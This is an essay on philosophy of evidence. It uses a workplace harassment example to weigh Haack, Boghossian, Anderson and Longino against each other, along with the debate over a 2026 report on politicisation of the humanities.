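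Haack's basic point is that we can't infer that something is so from the premise that it would be good if it were. That is hard to deny, but the first observer doesn't make this inference. She presumably wishes that the supervisor were not harassing anyone. Her wishes could still mislead her in other ways, for example if she has told all her friends what he is like and doesn't want to look foolish. Haack later borrowed the American philosopher Charles Peirce's term "sham reasoning" to describe making a case for a conclusion one has already decided to keep. A company does this when it hires an investigator in the hope that he finds nothing.

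### Boghossian on the standards of a community

One could defend the first observer by saying that the evidence justifies her belief by her community's standards, and the second observer's belief by his. Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, argued against views of this kind in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). One of his examples is Cardinal Bellarmine, who opposed Galileo and took Scripture to be evidence about the heavens. A relativist holds that Galileo's standards are no more correct than Bellarmine's. On this view, "What Galileo saw justifies believing that the Earth moves" is incomplete without "according to the standards we accept".

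Boghossian asks what these standards are. Presumably they are general statements about what justifies what, such as "If something looks red to you, that is a reason to believe it is red." But the relativist thinks no such statement is true as it stands. A community's standards are then a collection of untrue statements, and it is hard to see why anyone should care what follows from them. If the relativist also adds "according to our standards" to each standard, the standards refer only to themselves, and we never find out what they are.

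People use standards of evidence to find out about the world, and nobody thinks the rules of chess help with that. This difference counts against a relativist, who could answer that standards are rules like those of chess, and so neither true nor false.

Relativism would be a poor defence of the first observer because it would justify the judge in *Corne v. Bausch and Lomb* just as well.

### Two ways of studying divorce

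Haack's rule forbids substituting our wishes for evidence, but it doesn't cover what to do when our values have already influenced which evidence we collect. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson took up this problem in a 2004 article in the journal *Hypatia*, comparing two research programmes on divorce.

Judith Wallerstein and Joan Kelly began following sixty divorcing families in Marin County, California, in 1971. They thought of divorce mainly as a loss that breaks up a family, and looked for the damage it did. They offered participants counselling, which probably attracted people who were struggling, and they began without a comparison group of families who had stayed together.

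Abigail Stewart and her colleagues, who published their main results in 1997, were feminists and doubted that the traditional family was best for everyone. They saw divorce as a change that people adjust to over time, well or badly. So they asked about gains as well as losses, and they paid more attention to differences between families, which an average can hide. Suppose that after a divorce, half the children in a study gain four points on a scale of well-being because their parents no longer fight in front of them, and the other half lose six. The average change is a loss of one point, which makes divorce look slightly harmful to children, although half of them benefited and the other half lost much more than one point.

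Values influenced both teams' questions, their concept of divorce and the evidence they looked for. Anderson thinks this is legitimate as long as the values don't fix the answer in advance. A research design is biased if it can produce evidence for only one side of a dispute. Someone who had suffered badly from a divorce could say so to Stewart's team, whereas researchers who look only for damage will not discover benefits, however careful they are. By the same standard, a feminist study that asked only about personal growth would be biased too.

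Anderson also argues that values are not just wishes, because experience can count for or against them. A man who has put his career first may get the job he wanted and find that it makes him miserable. His disappointment is some evidence that he was wrong about what mattered. Anderson therefore thinks the danger is dogmatism, which can be about facts as well as values.

Her comparison is a good reply to the view that values can only get in the way of research. But it is a single case, and she chose it, so we can't infer from it how often feminist values improve or spoil a study. People who chose to divorce also have a motive to tell an interviewer that it did them good.

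Her criterion is easy to apply to harassment. An investigator might ask employees, "Has your supervisor made any sexual remarks or advances, and if so, did you welcome them?" The investigator wouldn't have thought of the question if nobody had cared about women's position at work, but an employee can answer it either way. An investigator who asked "How has your supervisor abused his power over you?" would learn little from the answers.

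### Criticism from people with other values

People rarely notice that they have fixed an answer in advance. Helen Longino argues that this is because evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, which are easy to overlook when everyone shares them. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) she sets out four conditions that make a community more objective. The community must have public places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and it must respond to criticism rather than merely tolerate it. Its members must share some standards that critics can appeal to, and they must weigh arguments by their merits, not by the power of the people who make them.

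An observer who dismisses every critic as insensitive breaks the second condition. Suppose the second observer points out that the woman was taking the stairs months before the supervisor joined the company, because she was training for a marathon. Even if he is insensitive, this is a good reason to think that her taking the stairs isn't evidence about the supervisor. The first observer should answer this point even if she believes her critic has a blind spot.

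The fourth condition has the opposite effect. Personnel directors and judges in 1975 could ignore secretaries with few consequences for themselves, so an opinion that survived criticism among them gained very little support from having done so. Haack would add that even the best discussion only makes a view accepted, not true, and that the evidence may be poor even when everybody has had a say. She is right about the difference, but one of the best ways for someone to find out whether her evidence is poor is to ask people who would like her to be wrong.

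### The humanities report of 2026

Twenty years after his book, Boghossian returned to the subject when the chancellors of Vanderbilt University and Washington University in St. Louis asked him to assemble a committee to find out whether political aims were distorting scholarship. The committee submitted its *Report on the State of Scholarship in the Humanities* (Boghossian, Appiah and colleagues, 2026) in April, and the report became public in June. The committee found both serious work and signs of politicisation in every field it studied, but admits that it lacks the quantitative evidence to establish how common the problems are.

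The ten members reject the idea that serious scholarship must be free of values. They say a philosopher who concludes that race-based preferences in hiring are unfair may campaign against them without being any less rigorous. They ask scholars only to keep a "minimal distinction" between accounts that are politically attractive and accounts that are true or well supported.

In section 4, the committee describes three ways in which politics distorts scholarship. Some scholars reject unwelcome results by pretending that science has already settled the question. Others hold that evidence is never enough to justify a claim about the human world, so a story's usefulness has to make up the difference. This is close to the argument Haack attacked in 1993. A third group denies that any facts, or any truths about what the evidence supports, are independent of political commitments. The committee regards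 the first practice as bad scholarship but not bad philosophy, and it spends most of the section attacking the other two.

It makes two main arguments against the third view. One is that nobody applies the view consistently, since progressive scholars who hold it don't concede that conservatives are entitled to think climate change is a hoax. The other, which goes back to Plato, is that if all justification depends on political values, so does the justification for the view itself, and anyone with different values may reject it.

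humeanbeing, in *Against Subjective Truth*, a blog essay largely sympathetic to the committee, points out that the second argument is not a knockout. A relativist can cheerfully accept that her own view is true only relative to a framework. That saves her from contradiction, but she then has little to say to people who don't share the framework.

The committee also gives the example of a widely reported 2023 study, which found that women hunt in 79% of foraging societies. Fifteen specialists reanalysed the data and found grave errors. The committee quotes its own internal report, which says that people believed the study because it undid the harm of gender stereotypes, and that it helped that all the authors were women. This may be true, but the committee doesn't show that the editors or reviewers reasoned this way, and journals also publish bad studies with no political message. The example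 does show that a politically attractive claim can be testable and false. Longino would expect critics to find such errors if they get a hearing.

### What the committee says about standpoint theory

The committee never mentions standpoint theory by name, but several critics have attacked it for what it says on the subject. In Biopolitical Philosophy's *Another Screed against the “Woke Mob” in Academia*, the philosopher Mich Ciurria writes that the committee puts standpoint epistemology on a par with astrology. In fact, the committee uses an astronomy department that has turned to astrology as an example of when university administrators may stop deferring to a department.

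Ciurria has a better case than this mistake suggests. The committee's first example of a relativist is the feminist philosopher Kathleen Lennon, who wrote in 1997 that most feminist epistemologists accept that "all knowledge is situated knowledge", which reflects the position of whoever produces it. That is roughly the situated knowledge thesis. Lennon denies that knowledge is a "neutral transparent reflection" of an independent reality, but someone can deny this and still think that such a reality exists and that some accounts of it are better than others. The quoted passage therefore doesn't show that Lennon was a relativist in the committee's sense, someone who holds that whether a belief counts as knowledge depends on contingent values or interests.

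The committee also quotes the anthropologist Christopher Loperena, who rejects "the myth of objectivity in science" and cites Donna Haraway in support. Haraway rejected relativism as firmly as she rejected the view from nowhere, and wanted people to be answerable for what they claim to see.

Other examples fit the charge much better. The anthropologist Fernando Villanea wrote that the value of his discipline is not the pursuit of truth, "because all truth is subjective". Not all the striking quotations fit so well. The committee says the legal scholar Khiara Bridges "endorses" the idea that truth is profoundly subjective, but Boghossian later described her as explaining it without explicitly endorsing it.

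The committee might have cleared up some of this by writing to the scholars it quoted, who also included the anthropologist Charles Hale. An introductory note to Hale (2026), *A Response to the Report on Scholarship in the Humanities*, says that a reporter contacted some of these scholars and found that nobody had told them about the report.

According to 3:16 AM's *My Initial Response to the Report on the State of Scholarship*, few feminist philosophers deny that there are facts. They ask whose testimony people have discounted and which questions nobody has thought to investigate. This fairly describes Wylie and Harding, among others. The reply is less convincing when it asks by whose standards the "minimal distinction" is minimal. Critics who say the committee misdescribed feminist philosophy rely on that distinction themselves, since they mean that its account is wrong, not merely that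 they dislike it. In a later part, 3:16 AM credits the committee's report with a discussion of standpoint epistemology that it doesn't contain, but rightly adds that whether social location affects what people can know is a proper philosophical question.

A sociologist on the committee described its target more carefully in a summary quoted in Leiter (2026), *A fair summary of the “Boghossian Report” by one of its co-authors*. According to the summary, the committee objects to rejecting objectivity and a knowable reality, but not to "acknowledging challenges to objectivity" and trying to deal with them. Most standpoint theorists reject neither objectivity nor a knowable reality, so this objection does not apply to them.

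### Does the evidence depend on what is at stake?

Jason Stanley, in *On the Philosophical Muddle that is The Report*, accuses the committee of treating an open question as closed, the same fault it finds in others. He suggests that the committee calls its own view settled science. It doesn't, but it does call the case against relativism about knowledge "overwhelming", which is hardly more cautious. In 2005 Stanley had defended pragmatic encroachment, the view that the stakes affect whether someone knows something, as with the two bank customers. Rima Basu, Mark Schroeder and Sarah Moss have since defended versions in which moral considerations matter as well. So Stanley is right that the view that evidence depends on interests is still taken seriously in analytic philosophy, Boghossian's own tradition.

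Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law at Chicago, notes in *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux* (2026) that Rudolf Carnap thought that we choose a linguistic framework for practical reasons, and that questions such as whether chairs exist have objective answers only within a framework. Boghossian answered that he was attacking only the claim that evidence always depends on *political* or moral values. Leiter accepted that this makes Carnap irrelevant to the dispute, and he agrees with the committee that politics must not determine a field's conclusions in advance.

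Boghossian replied to Stanley and other critics in July 2026 with *On the Subordination of Scholarship to Politics*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. He argues that pragmatic encroachment, even if true, only changes how much evidence a claim needs. It is "non-directional", meaning that it doesn't favour one conclusion over its rival. The committee was objecting to scholars who let their politics determine their conclusions, often by accepting a claim on thin evidence because it seems to protect a vulnerable group.

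A small calculation helps to sort this out. Suppose a manager has to decide whether to treat the supervisor's conduct as harassment. If she does so wrongly, the harm is *a*. If she wrongly ignores harassment, the harm is *b*. With confidence *p* that it is harassment, she can expect (1 − *p*) × *a* of harm from acting and *p* × *b* from doing nothing. She should therefore act if

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

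If a false accusation and missed harassment are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50% confidence that harassment occurred. If a false accusation is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%, and if missed harassment is four times as bad, it is 20%. A manager who is 60% confident should act in the first and third cases but not in the second. Her values change what she ought to do without changing how confident she is.

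Boghossian is therefore right that moving the bar doesn't make weak evidence strong. But "non-directional" is too strong, because when one mistake is worse than the other, the bar is higher for one answer than for the other. Stanley, for example, says his view implies that work with harmful practical consequences, such as a defence of scientific racism, needs especially good evidence before a journal publishes it. If the people who set such a bar all have the same politics, they can keep raising it for conclusions they dislike, so that no evidence ever counts as good enough. The remedy is to state in advance where the bar is for each answer, and why.

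In a comment under Boghossian's article, Stanley objects that the moving bar was only a simple model. On other versions of his view, practical factors partly determine a person's degree of confidence, or even what counts as her evidence, so they would affect the 60% itself. These versions help the first observer much less. She would become more confident that the supervisor is harassing the woman because more depended on it, not because of anything he had done, and Haack's complaint would then apply to her.

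Stanley also doubts that any single principle separates good work in the humanities from bad. Boghossian partly agrees, since he says relativism had nothing to do with some of the worst cases. In 2017, more than 800 people called on *Hypatia* to retract an article by Rebecca Tuvel on gender and race, partly because she had not engaged enough with work by women of colour. This criticism was fair if that work contained an argument she should have answered, but the usual remedy is to publish the argument. In *Report on Scholarship in Philosophy*, a sequel by two members of the committee, Fine and Rosen (2026) consider philosophy generally healthy apart from research on sex and gender, where they think campaigns like this one suppress dissent. In *The Vanderbilt Report’s Sub-Report on Philosophy*, Weinberg (2026) thinks they overlook how badly some philosophers on both sides treat each other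 online, which makes it hard for them to argue in good faith elsewhere. Neither explanation requires anyone to doubt that there are facts, since people can also refuse to listen to critics because they are sure they already have the facts.

### Where the disagreement really is

Few people in this dispute think that wishing makes something true. Harding rejected the idea that all beliefs are equally valid, Wylie judges claims by how well they fit and explain the evidence, and Alice Crary thinks harassment can be a wholly objective fact. All three deny that neutrality is the only or best way to learn such facts, and the committee doesn't require neutrality either.

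Some of the confusion comes from arguing that because nobody is free of bias, no statement is objectively true. humeanbeing objects that this confuses objective people with objective truths. Neutral language can also hide facts. culturedopinion's post *on objectivity* gives the example of reporters who write "officer-involved shooting" when a police officer has shot someone.

In his July article, Boghossian says that values may legitimately influence which projects we choose, which words we use and "how we refine the meanings of vague words". "Harassment" is a vague word, and officials and legislators drew its boundaries partly according to what they wanted to prevent. Boghossian and the standpoint theorists can agree on this much.

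Boghossian and Crary may disagree about how we apply the word once we have refined it. Boghossian's picture suggests that we can then tell from the evidence whether it applies. Crary and John McDowell think that people also need an evaluative understanding to apply it to new cases, because no definition covers them all. If they are right, values have a role, though a limited one, in assessing the evidence as well as in choosing the question. Someone may need to understand why being unable to refuse is bad for a secretary in order to see what her silence means, but her silence can still turn out to mean something else.

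### Could the charge turn out to be false?

The first observer can test her claim by writing down, before investigating further, what would make her withdraw it. She calls the conduct harassment because the woman doesn't want it and can't easily refuse it, so she should withdraw the charge if she learns that the woman started the joke and enjoys it. She should at least reconsider if she finds that the man has no influence over the woman's job and that, when employees told him to stop, he stopped at once and they lost nothing by it.

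The observer then has to revise her confidence in light of the answers. Suppose she is 60% confident that the woman minded, and asks her. She thinks 40% of women who minded would admit it to a colleague, and 5% of those who didn't mind would say they did. If the woman says she minded, the observer's confidence should rise to 92%. If the woman says she didn't, it should fall to 49%, and no further, because a frightened woman might deny it. If only 10% of women who minded would admit it, a denial should lower the observer's confidence just to 59%, and she needs a better source than this conversation.

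A denial can't properly *raise* her confidence if an admission would raise it too. Her confidence before she asks has to equal the average of what it would be after each answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

0.26 × 92% + 0.74 × 49% ≈ 60%.

An observer who would become more confident that a woman was harassed no matter what the woman said is no longer testing that claim. Catharine MacKinnon's warning that silence is poor evidence of consent passes this test, because poor evidence is still some evidence. The idea that a woman's denial proves how frightened she is would fail it, unless the observer also thinks that an open complaint would count against harassment.

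How much the woman's vulnerability matters is harder to test when everyone agrees about the rest. The observer can still ask whether she would say the same about a female manager and a male clerk in the same position. She can also follow Anderson's suggestion that experience bears on values, by talking to women who once had a boss like this and now have secure jobs elsewhere. If most of them, with nothing left to fear, said that having such a boss had never been a burden and that they would not have wanted anyone to interfere, she would have some reason to think she had overestimated the harm. This evidence is imperfect because people adapt and forget, and because treatment that most women can tolerate may still wrong one of them.

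The second observer should take the same test. If he insists it would be flirting even if the woman had asked the supervisor to stop and then lost her best shifts, he can't complain that the first observer's view is impossible to refute.
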